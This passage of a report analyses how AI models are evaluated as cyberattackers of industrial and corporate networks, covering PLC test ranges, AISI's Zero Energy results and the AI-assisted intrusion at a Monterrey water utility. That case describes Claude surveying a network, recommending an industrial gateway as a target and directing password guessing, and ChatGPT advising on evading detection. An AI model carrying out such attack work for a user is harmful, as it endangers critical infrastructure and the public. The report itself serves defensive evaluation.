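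A physical model also has properties that nobody programmed, unlike that limit. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States has a scale model of a water treatment plant with real pumps, valves, tanks and sensors. The tanks can overflow, and the operators can lose track of what the plant is doing.

People in training can also see the damage. Green lights on the physical model represent the ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the water, and PNNL (2024) quotes a description of defenders watching them flicker or go off during an attack. An AI model that works through text can't see the lights, so it depends on the process data it can read. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of their runs with more detailed readings. Among the runs that changed a relevant value, the share that sustained the harmful condition rose from 44% to 64%. Testers therefore need to report what the AI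 model could monitor as well as what it could control.

### What each attempt costs

The 240 runs took 118 hours of PLC time, or about half an hour each. Only one model at a time can use a PLC, since two models changing the same set point would interfere with each other's tests. The runs would take at least 29.5 hours on four PLCs working in parallel, and almost five days on one. A range made of virtual machines can avoid this queue by running more copies.

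Resets add to the time each test takes. Before each run, software restored the PLC's values and the simulated process, read the values back, and checked that the PLC was in the right mode. If a check failed, the run did not start. Resetting a real tank would also require draining it.

Zhou and colleagues tested each combination of PLC and process before any model attacked it. They ran it for an hour without an attacker to check that it stayed normal. Then they used a prepared script, hidden from the models, to confirm that the harmful condition was possible. Without the script, an equipment fault could have looked like a failure by the model.

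Even with these checks, the results varied. Each of the five models made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations. Of the resulting 80 sets of three attempts, 42 had no successes, 12 had three, and 26 were mixed, so a single attempt in any of those 26 could have shown either success or failure. Because the researchers had verified the resets, most of the variation probably came from the models. On a range without verified resets, it would be hard to tell whether a model had succeeded by chance or because equipment had been left in the wrong state, such as a valve left half open.

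The risk of damage also limits what testers can measure. Zhou and colleagues simulated the process so that nothing would break, limited each model to ten successful operations per second on the PLC, and ruled out actions that manage the controller itself. Booz Allen had people approve any physical movement on its private factory testbed. Such rules protect equipment and staff, but a real intruder would not follow them. For example, a model might be able to stop a PLC by flooding it with requests, but a test with a traffic limit would not reveal this.

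### ARIES: grid hardware joined to emulated networks

The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* (2026) describes the ARIES range, which combines grid-scale hardware with emulation and simulation. The emulation software behaves like a particular device or network and exchanges the same messages, while the simulation calculates the physics of the grid. This lets researchers study real equipment as part of a much larger grid than a laboratory could build.

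The laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, offers ARIES for studying threats and checking security products without affecting live systems. Its summary of the range mentions no test of an AI model as an attacker. Such a test could show whether one device's failure spreads through a grid, which a test on a single PLC cannot.

A mixed range could also reduce the cost of testing. Testers could let a model make hundreds of attempts on the software parts, then repeat the successful attacks on the hardware. If an attack worked only because the emulated device lacked some quirk of the real one, it would probably fail on the hardware. This method would miss attacks that fail in software but would work on real equipment, so testers could also repeat some of the failed attacks.

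### Locked Shields 2026

NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs Locked Shields, an annual exercise in which teams defend an invented country's infrastructure against attackers. In April 2026, 16 teams had to keep power flowing during sustained attacks. The SANS Institute, a security training company, built the power generation part of the range with 69 industrial devices and 99 virtual machines, or about four devices and six virtual machines per team if divided evenly.

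SANS Institute (2026) describes the system as "not a replica", and Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* contrasts it with a simulation. They list PLCs, HMIs, workstations and network hardware, but no turbine or generator. The controls were real, but the power station they operated was most likely simulated. In that respect, the range probably resembled the PLC tests by Zhou and colleagues more than PNNL's water plant.

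SANS connected its power stations to a transmission grid that the NATO centre had built. An attack on the grid affected every team, and if one team's generator failed, its neighbours ran short of power. This is good training, because real grids depend on one another in the same way, but it would complicate a test of AI models. If 16 copies of a model each attacked a different team's station, the first success could weaken the neighbouring stations and make the other attacks easier, so the results would not count as 16 independent attempts. Testers could disconnect the stations, but they would lose the interdependence that SANS had added.

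The human defenders would also make results hard to compare. The SANS Institute reports that some teams arrived with their own tools for inspecting industrial traffic, while others had to adapt during the exercise. A model's success would depend partly on which team it faced, and a team that had seen the attack once would be better prepared the second time. AISI's ranges avoid this problem because they have no defenders.

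SANS restored every component to a verified state overnight. A test of AI models on the same schedule would allow one attempt per day. Ten attempts by each of five models would then take 50 days, and the models might already be on sale by the time the test ended.

Alias Robotics says in *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* that its models and CAI, the scaffold from the Dragos contest, ran semi-autonomous defences during Locked Shields 2026. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it doesn't show how well an AI attacker would have done against the 16 teams.

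### An AI attacker on PNNL's water plant

In summer 2025, PNNL used an AI agent called ALOHA to attack the model water plant it runs for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes ALOHA as a way to rebuild known attacks so that defenders can check whether their protections work. A person enters a written description of an attack, and ALOHA turns it into steps and runs them against an isolated copy of the target. The defenders then improve their protections and run the attack again.

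ALOHA is a scaffold around Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer among Anthropic's most capable models when the company published its account of the test. ALOHA works with Caldera, an existing open-source program for imitating attackers, and has ready-made tools for some actions. On the water plant, it took three hours to rebuild an attack of more than 100 steps, a task that PNNL estimates would normally take weeks.

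That estimate isn't based on timing a human team on the same attack. In another example, from SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Kristopher Willis, one of the researchers, says that turning a criminal group's leaked handbook of 30 to 40 pages into working attacks took a person 20 to 30 days a few years ago and takes ALOHA about an hour. The handbook was for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, so his example is evidence of speed on IT systems.

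Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that in one run, a ready-made tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed and Claude switched to another known method. Loc Truong, who leads the project, told SIGNAL Media that ALOHA had departed from the team's original plan but had reached the objective. This is evidence of persistence, though the obstacle was again in ordinary IT.

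PNNL gave its agent an account of the attack, so the water plant test measured how well the agent could carry out a plan it had largely been given. The test doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4 could have found a route to the pumps by itself. Booz Allen's models had to work out more of the attack themselves.

The scale model can show an overflowing tank or badly treated water, but PNNL also doesn't report whether ALOHA caused either, or how many of the 100 steps involved controllers. It doesn't give a success rate or the number of runs, so the three hours may be typical or may come from the best run. A single fast reconstruction is enough to show that ALOHA can save defenders time, which was PNNL's main aim, but estimating the risk from an attacker would also require data on failures.

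We found no published OT test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI covered the corporate range and 41 tasks on exploiting browser software, but reported no industrial range. In the browser tasks, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so in about half.

### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker: AI as target and as attacker

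In Mjölnir, a US government testbed launched in April 2026, the AI model is the target of the attacks. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) explains that energy companies can upload a model they use to plan or run the grid, then subject it to attacks. For example, an attacker might alter the input to a utility's forecasting model so that it predicts too little demand. Mjölnir measures how likely a model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how well it performs when something fails.

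A good result on Mjölnir shows that a model resists manipulation, but it doesn't show whether the model can break into a substation. Results from TAIGR, a programme at the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), don't show this either, although its equipment is far larger than Mjölnir's. INL tests AI-assisted control systems on a full-scale power grid that can operate at up to 138 kilovolts.

In July 2026 the department announced Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to large language models and agents in OT. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), operators can use Stormbreaker to study how well AI supports defence and how adversaries could use AI. It could therefore test the ability that Mjölnir leaves out. The announcement contains no results and doesn't mention physical equipment, so the testbed may be only software.

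Stormbreaker offers two methods. In the first, testers change one or more parts of the set-up, such as the instructions, the tools or the target network, and measure the effect. This could show how much of a score depends on the scaffold, which made a large difference in the substation tests by Keppler and colleagues. In the second, testers make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails, which would find the limit that Booz Allen's test did not reach.

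Both methods need a lot of runs. Three versions each of the instructions, the tools and the network would give 27 combinations, and ten attempts at each would make 270 runs. At Zhou and colleagues' average of half an hour per run, those would occupy a single PLC for 135 hours, not counting resets. Testers with real equipment would probably have to try only a few combinations on it and run the rest in software.

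## The intrusion at a Mexican water utility

In January 2026, an unidentified attacker using commercial AI models got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Anthropic's Claude found a possible route from there to the industrial systems, but the attacker apparently never reached them. Dragos's *AI in the Breach* calls this an early real-world case of an attacker using commercial AI to identify and target industrial systems.

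### The campaign and its victims

The utility was one target in a campaign against Mexican public bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the campaign through publicly accessible records of the attacks, including long conversations with Claude. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker wanted the identities of government employees and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

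The number of victims is uncertain. Cybersecurity Dive cites Gambit's count of nine government agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations plus the utility. Among the named victims, the national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied a breach. The utility did not immediately comment.

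Gambit asked Dragos, the firm behind the contest that CAI entered, to examine the attack on the utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts written by AI. It published its report on 6 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

### From the office network to the gateway

The table below combines accounts from Dragos, Claims Journal, Cybersecurity Dive and SecurityWeek, whose article *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* gives further details from the Dragos report.

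| Stage | Human attacker | AI models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Sought government identities and asked Claude where else to find them | Produced reports naming internal systems to attack next | About a dozen organisations compromised |
| Entering the utility's office network | Role unclear | Role unclear | Access in January 2026 |
| Exploring the network | Told Claude to gather intelligence | Claude surveyed the network and noticed an industrial gateway | Possible route to OT found within hours |
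| Trying the gateway | Had not asked for OT systems | Claude recommended the target and directed two rounds of password guessing | Every guess failed |
| Stealing data | Turned to data elsewhere | Claude built the tools; OpenAI's GPT models sorted data and wrote reports in Spanish | No reported effect on the water supply |

It is unclear whether the attacker used AI to break into the utility. Gambit found that AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work across the campaign, but that the attacker broke into several of the organisations by hand.

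The gateway was a server that passed data between the industrial systems and the office network. It also had a web page for monitoring and controlling equipment, which Claude found during its survey. Claude recognised what the software was for, rated it valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target.

Dragos stresses that Claude did this without prior OT-specific context. The attacker had supplied none, but Claude could still draw on its training, and the vendor's documentation is public. A person would probably have learned the product's purpose in a few minutes by searching for its name, but someone looking for personal records might never have searched.

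The login page required only a password. Claude compiled lists of default passwords and passwords related to the utility, but none worked, and the attacker gave up on the gateway after two rounds.

With the correct password, the attacker might have gained live control of equipment, as Booz Allen's model did through its gateway. To cause a chosen physical effect, the attacker would still have had to learn how the process worked, as in Assante and Lee's second stage.

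### Evidence that the attacker did not reach the controls

Dragos found no sign of an OT breach after the failed guesses. SecurityWeek adds that the attacker gained no view of the utility's industrial operations, so the intruder apparently could not read data such as tank levels. WaterISAC, which shares threat information within the water sector, repeated Dragos's finding a day after the Dragos report in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), but its notice summarises Dragos's work and does not independently confirm it.

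The evidence in these accounts comes mostly from the attacker's scripts and conversations with Claude. These are an unusually good record of what the attacker did through AI, but a poorer record of anything done by hand. The gateway's login records would be better evidence of whether a login succeeded. Still, the attacker asked Claude for help with so much that a successful login would probably have left some trace there.

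### What the AI changed

The case supports the claim that AI reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed, especially in the office network. Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program and kept revising it when parts failed. A separate program for controlling compromised computers went from a basic version to a fully working one within two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut the development of such tools from days or weeks to hours, but this is a judgement, because nobody timed a comparable attacker working without AI. Experts interviewed for Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) similarly said that, in attacks on utilities generally, AI reduces the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses without fundamentally changing how attackers get in.

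The evidence about OT expertise is weaker, because the intrusion stopped before anyone had to operate a pump or interpret a PLC's memory. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge", but the intrusion can't support a claim that broad. Dragos argues more narrowly that far more attackers know IT than OT, and that a model that points out industrial systems can direct some of them there. The model only has to recognise what it has found, which Claude did in this case.

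There is no evidence that AI found a new technique. Dragos says the attack tools were built from publicly documented methods and that the models added no new OT-specific capability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) similarly reports that other operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 did not depend on any entirely novel technique, but that AI took over work that used to require whole teams.

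The Mexican case doesn't imply that attackers using AI are limited to known weaknesses, since familiar techniques can also exploit new flaws. In one of Anthropic's cases, a politically motivated attacker used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and the attack worked on at least four sites.

There is also no evidence that AI caused a physical effect in Monterrey. The closest example in Anthropic's report involves criminals who broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. The report doesn't say that they did so. Nobody has publicly attributed the 2026 attacks on US water utilities and a UK gas-turbine plant to AI. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) reports suspicions that Iran-linked groups attacked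 the US utilities.

### What the AI developers and investigators add

Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It said Claude had occasionally refused requests during the campaign. According to Gambit, Claude warned the user about malicious intent at the start but later ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic's September report on misuse doesn't include the intrusion among its case studies, so the detailed public account comes from Gambit and Dragos.

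OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts. It told reporters that its tools had refused requests that broke its rules, but Gambit says that ChatGPT advised the attacker on how to move through networks and helped calculate how likely the operation was to be detected. Both could be partly true, because a model might refuse an openly malicious request but answer a similar one that looks like routine administration.

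The bans may not have ended the campaign. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes AI-assisted intrusions between April and June 2026 whose targets included municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. It discusses them alongside Gambit's findings but doesn't explicitly say that the same people were responsible. It mentions data theft but no attempt to reach OT.

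Both firms that investigated the Monterrey intrusion had a commercial interest in it. Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos sells OT monitoring, and argues that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities also need to detect intruders inside their industrial networks. That may be good advice, but the only reported obstacle at Monterrey was a preventive measure, a password that Claude couldn't guess. Dragos also plays down the more alarming interpretation of the case, though. It wrote in May that it had not seen real attackers use autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure.

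### Comparing the intrusion with a range run

The human attacker in Monterrey set the goals, which did not include reaching OT, and had other data to steal when the guesses failed. Stopping after two rounds was therefore partly a decision about where to direct effort. A model told to reach the controllers on the Cooling Tower range can't improve its score by stealing other data, so it keeps working towards the goal the designer set until it finishes, gives up or uses its token budget.

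A model can also fail in a real network for reasons that a range rules out. AISI designed its range The Last Ones with a route to the end, so a model that doesn't finish has missed something it could have found. The utility's gateway may have had no such route. Its password may have been too strong for any attacker to guess, in which case a much better model would have failed in the same way. Claude may instead have overlooked another route, such as an engineer's remote-access account, or the attacker may have lost interest. The failed guesses don't show which explanation is right.

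The results in the office networks are just as hard to compare. According to AISI, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, but months earlier this attacker had used older models to compromise about a dozen real organisations. This doesn't show that the range underestimated those models, because the attacker could step in when a model got stuck and could skip a difficult organisation for an easier one. Stealing a database may also require much less than taking over a whole network. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in its report, so a model's ability to finish an attack alone is a poor measure of the harm it can help someone do.

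However, the intrusion shows what one person obtained from Claude even though it sometimes refused. For its July tests on The Last Ones, AISI switched off the safeguards of the leading US models, so those tests measure what the models can do when they don't refuse.

Even if the conditions had matched, one attempt would be weak evidence of how a model would score on a range. Suppose one model gets through a gateway like this in 30% of attempts, the completion rate of the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint on Cooling Tower, and another never does. The first will fail a single attempt 70% of the time, and the second always will. A failure is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely with the second model, which makes it very weak evidence about which kind of model the attacker had.

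To check range scores against real attacks, researchers would need data on many intrusions involving known models, including the ones that failed early. This data would be hard to collect because investigators mostly see attackers who make mistakes, and more careful attackers may never appear in it. Gambit found publicly accessible records, and Unit 42 could study attackers' methods because they had left a server exposed. The published accounts also don't give the number of organisations that the Mexican attacker tried and failed to enter, so researchers can't calculate a success rate from the dozen or so victims.

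The intrusion suggests a test that ranges could add. Cooling Tower measures whether a model can carry out an industrial attack when that is its task, but in Monterrey Claude proposed an industrial target to someone who had asked for something else. Testers could tell a model to steal personnel records from a network that also contains an industrial gateway, then count how often it recommends the gateway as a target. Repeated runs would show whether Claude's suggestion was typical or rare.

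## Zero Energy: a hardened network without a planted attack path

To find the limit of models' ability in IT attacks, AISI tested them on a harder network, a range called Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed. The range simulates the office and research network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it does not simulate a power plant, and it contains no industrial equipment, such as pumps or breakers, for an attacker to reach.

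### Three domains and one password

AISI spent five months on the range. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture.

The network has three separately administered domains, for corporate, management, and research and development systems. Each is its own forest in Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions on a Windows network. A forest is the outermost boundary in Active Directory. An administrator of one forest has no automatic rights in another, so a password stolen from a corporate administrator should be useless in the research domain. Stouffer and colleagues advise a similar separation between a plant's accounts and its office accounts.

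Several other protections make the network harder to attack than The Last Ones. Staff log in through one central service. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, so an intruder who infects an everyday laptop can't capture those passwords there. Machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them and run endpoint protection that looks for malicious programs.

Each model started on a machine with common attack tools and a connection to the network, but no account in any domain. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove this by supplying the password hash of the domain's built-in administrator account. A hash is a code computed from the password, and an intruder can often use it to log in without knowing the password. AISI gave the models this objective and no hints. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au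 compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the models had no internet access and that AISI monitored them separately to keep them within the test.

A program can check a hash as easily as the hidden string in a CTF, and scoring is all-or-nothing in both cases. Unlike a CTF designer, who puts the string where a player can find it, AISI had not prepared a way to reach the hash.

### What the absence of a planted path changes

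On The Last Ones, a model faces only the kinds of weakness that the designers thought of, and it may have seen similar ones in published exercises. On Zero Energy, it has to find a weakness that nobody left deliberately, so a success is stronger evidence of original work. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the network might have no attack path at all. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, could have meant that the task was impossible, but the two Astra models completed it.

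Partial progress is also harder to score. AISI wrote the steps of The Last Ones, so it could count how many a model completed. Without a planned route, testers would have to decide afterwards which discoveries counted as progress, and two models might take different routes. The time a human would need is harder to estimate too, because an expert would first have to find a way in.

A network with no planted attack path can still contain mistakes. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another site's summary, reports that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the objective in the design. But the models attacked a running network, where one router did not work as the designers intended.

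### The results

The figures below come from Help Net Security and from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The costs are for model usage at public prices.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed; an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short | 42.6 hours | $429 |
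| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence of a high success rate but not of a perfect one. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would have a 7% chance of succeeding in all twelve (0.8^12). If the interrupted run counted as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's rate would be 92%, and the difference between the two Astra models would not be meaningful. Completion rates on this range can no longer rank the two models, so time and cost are more useful comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of the time GPT-6 Astra did and cost about 60% less.

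The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Several headlines used the five-hour figure, but the median run took almost three times as long.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. With a budget of 50 million, which AISI has used for its short tasks, at least half of the model's runs would have stopped before reaching the objective.

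Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs with a median length of 15.4 hours would not fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several copies of the range at once.

### From no successes to all of them

The apparent leap from no ability in GPT-5.6 Sol to mastery in GPT-6 Astra may be exaggerated, because the test uses a single network with one all-or-nothing objective. If the older model just barely fails to get past one obstacle and the newer model succeeds, they can score 0% and 100% even though their abilities are fairly close.

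Irregular, the company that worked with AISI on token budgets, tested the same two models on a wider set of tasks, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large but more gradual gains. On tests against real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, called Elite. On multi-step scenarios, the average rose from 27% to 59%. GPT-6 Astra is clearly the stronger attacker, but it still failed most of the medium and hard challenges.

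The models' methods on Zero Energy are better evidence of a new ability than their completion rate. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

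However, the new behaviour could come partly from the harder task. The earlier ranges may have given models little reason to do research, because a model that can finish by finding a reused password and an outdated program doesn't need to. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's logs with those of the Astra models on Zero Energy would help separate the two explanations, because all three faced the same network.

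AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's classification of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) describes the "Critical" threshold as the ability to develop and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets without human help. The runs fit this description reasonably well if a network can count as "protected" without people monitoring it.

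The results don't show how OpenAI's models rank against those of other developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* says the tests show the Astra models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but the comparison uses Mythos Preview's April result on The Last Ones, a different network. AISI says only that it expects to test other developers' models in the future.

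### A router error at the start

AISI intended the models to start outside the protected part of the network and first break into an externally reachable machine. A misconfigured router let them skip that break-in. From the starting machine, they could make their connections appear to come from inside the network. This let them contact protected services and the servers that manage each domain's accounts, though they still had no passwords.

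This weakens the claim that the models broke in from outside. AISI acknowledges that the models started from a position of "assumed compromise", so the test in effect took the first break-in for granted, as the institute's earlier ranges had done openly. The runs are still evidence that the models could get from a network connection to control of the research domain, but poor evidence that they could have got past the outer machines.

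The error also makes AISI's forecast harder to judge. Engadget reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". But AISI's forecast was for the network it had designed, and the models attacked an easier one. Progress in AI probably explains most of the surprise, since GPT-5.6 Sol had no success on the range. It is unknown how much longer the intended network would have held.

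AISI plans to isolate parts of the network from each other more strictly and to test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. If the Astra models still succeed from the inside but fail from the outside, the outer machines are a real obstacle. If they succeed from both, the router error mattered little.

### Other conditions that helped the models

AISI disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions of its models. The results may therefore better indicate what a future open-weight model of equal ability could do than what an ordinary customer could get the Astra models to do.

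The range had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms. In April, AISI said it wanted to simulate networks with both endpoint detection and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy has endpoint protection but still lacks incident response. The median run took 15 hours, which would have given a good security team plenty of time to react if it had noticed the attack.

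AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in an isolated part of a computer's memory. These protections rely on virtualisation and worked badly on the range's machines, which were already virtual. Because the attack was a search for credentials, Credential Guard might have blocked some useful intermediate steps, but the completion rates don't show how many runs it would have stopped.

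The Windows machines had only the security updates available before September 2026, so they were more than two months out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked them. A careful company would have installed newer updates, though many plants would not have.

In other respects the network may have been harder to attack than a real one. It was small, with no old, forgotten systems and no real users who might reuse a password or open a malicious attachment. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use to manage logins. An attacker in a typical company would find more to exploit but would also face defences that the range didn't include.

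AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved them. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but the Mexican campaign suggests that such help could matter a lot.

### What stronger IT skills mean for a plant

In April 2026, the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower. A model that can take over a hardened Windows network without a planted attack path is much less likely to get stuck there. However, its completion rate on Cooling Tower still can't exceed the rate at which it completes the OT steps after reaching them, and Zero Energy gives no estimate of that rate.

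The result is somewhat relevant to the plant itself, because many operator workstations and SCADA servers run Windows. An intruder with administrative control of them could use the operators' own software, much as the attackers did in Ukraine in 2015. If the water utility managed its plant computers as a separate domain, like the research domain in Zero Energy, the Astra results would be a reason not to rely on that separation alone. Making the tank overflow while the screen shows a normal level would still require knowledge that Zero Energy does not test.

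Because of the router error, Zero Energy is a poor test of the protection plants depend on most, the firewalls that stop office computers from contacting the control network. The models could contact the protected servers from the start, so they had to defeat the logins but not a firewall of this kind. A plant with a one-way gateway might therefore resist even a model that always solves Zero Energy. But misconfiguring a router is an ordinary mistake. AISI missed this one in its own review, and a utility with a small IT staff could easily miss a similar one.

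The Astra models tested one hypothesis after another for 15 hours. Doing that would also be riskier in a plant, where a wrong guess can ruin a PLC, as happened in Forescout's experiment.

### The NCSC's response

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, published a response on the same day. He called the result a significant step up, but wrote that it should not be read as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He added that it is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

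His estimate of the present risk is more worrying. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His estimate therefore depends on the NCSC's knowledge of UK companies as well as on the test. He also said, according to Diario TI, that such attacks would be detectable, though this helps only if defenders react in time.

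Haigh expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months behind the best closed models. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so with the same lag an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and March 2027. AISI made a similar estimate in July but warned that it did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's later result on The Last Ones gave some reason to think they could. Haigh's looser date of "during 2027" seems sensible given how little evidence there is.

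Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, including decisions to accept a known risk, as probably out of date. He also advises them to remove unnecessary internet access, know who owns each exposed system, protect administrators' accounts, and practise isolating and restoring systems. He acknowledges that none of this advice is new, but says it is now more urgent.

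Some of the advice is hard to follow in a plant. Haigh wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, but a plant may need days or weeks to arrange an outage. He also recommends replacing or taking offline any internet-facing system that its owner can't scan, patch or monitor. The water utility can't switch off an old SCADA server that its operators need, but it can disconnect the server from the internet and restrict which office computers can contact it.

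Four weeks earlier, the NCSC's annual review had called a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware on critical infrastructure highly likely by 2028, according to the Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, attributed the danger to old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale, not to new ways of attacking. Such an attack does not require any skill with controllers, since a utility that loses its billing system or its engineers' workstations may have to stop work or run its pumps by hand.

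## What a halt at the IT or OT steps shows

As models' IT skills improve, more runs on industrial ranges should reach the controllers, and some will stop there. A run that stops at an office password and one that stops at a PLC both count as failures, but they are evidence about different abilities.

### The arithmetic of a sequential test

Suppose that a range has *n* steps in a fixed order. Let p₁ be the chance that a model passes the first step, p₂ the chance that it passes the second once it has passed the first, and so on. The chance of completing the range is the product of these:

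P(completion) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The model attempts a step only after completing all the earlier ones, so a run that stops at step two provides no evidence about whether the model could complete step five.

In a hypothetical range with four IT steps followed by three OT steps, a model that passes each IT step half the time will reach the OT steps in 6.25% of its runs (0.5^4). The chance that it never reaches them in ten runs is 52% (0.9375^10). Even a model that is perfect at OT would therefore score zero on the OT steps in more than half of such ten-run tests, the same score that a model that knows nothing about PLCs would always get.

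A completion rate above zero also doesn't show whether a model fails at the IT steps, the OT steps or both. On the invented seven-step range, a model that passed each step 84% of the time would have a completion rate of about 30%, the same as the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's on Cooling Tower. The rate would also be about 30% if the model failed only at OT steps and passed each of those 67% of the time, or if it failed only at IT steps and passed each of those 74% of the time.

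Publishing the number of runs that reach each stage removes most of this ambiguity. Zhou and colleagues did so for their 240 runs, all of which started with a network path to a PLC:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 | 80% |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 | 74% |
| Changed any value | 141 | 99% |
| Changed a value linked to the process | 137 | 97% |
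| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 | 84% |
| Sustained the harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 | 65% |

The six shares multiply to 31%, the overall success rate. Most of the losses came at the first two stages and the last two. A model that could read data from a PLC could almost always change something in it.

The same experiment shows that a halt at an early step can hide a model's ability to carry out later ones. Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 made 72 runs in total against two of the four PLCs and never read any data from them. On the other two PLCs, with the same four processes, they sustained the harmful condition in 22 of 72 runs. Someone who tested only the first two PLCs might have concluded that these models can't manipulate a process.

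Each probability in the product has to be conditional on success at the earlier steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a model succeeds at everything in half of its runs and fails at everything in the other half, perhaps because it either understands the network at the start or never does. Two steps tested separately would each have a 50% success rate, and multiplying those rates gives 25%, but the model would actually complete both steps in 50% of its runs.

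### How much ten attempts can show

Small samples add to the uncertainty. The exact 95% confidence interval for the completion rate runs from about 7% to 65% after 3 completions in 10 attempts, and from 0% to 31% after none in 10. The upper limit is 31% in the second case because a model with that true completion rate would still fail all ten attempts about 2.5% of the time.

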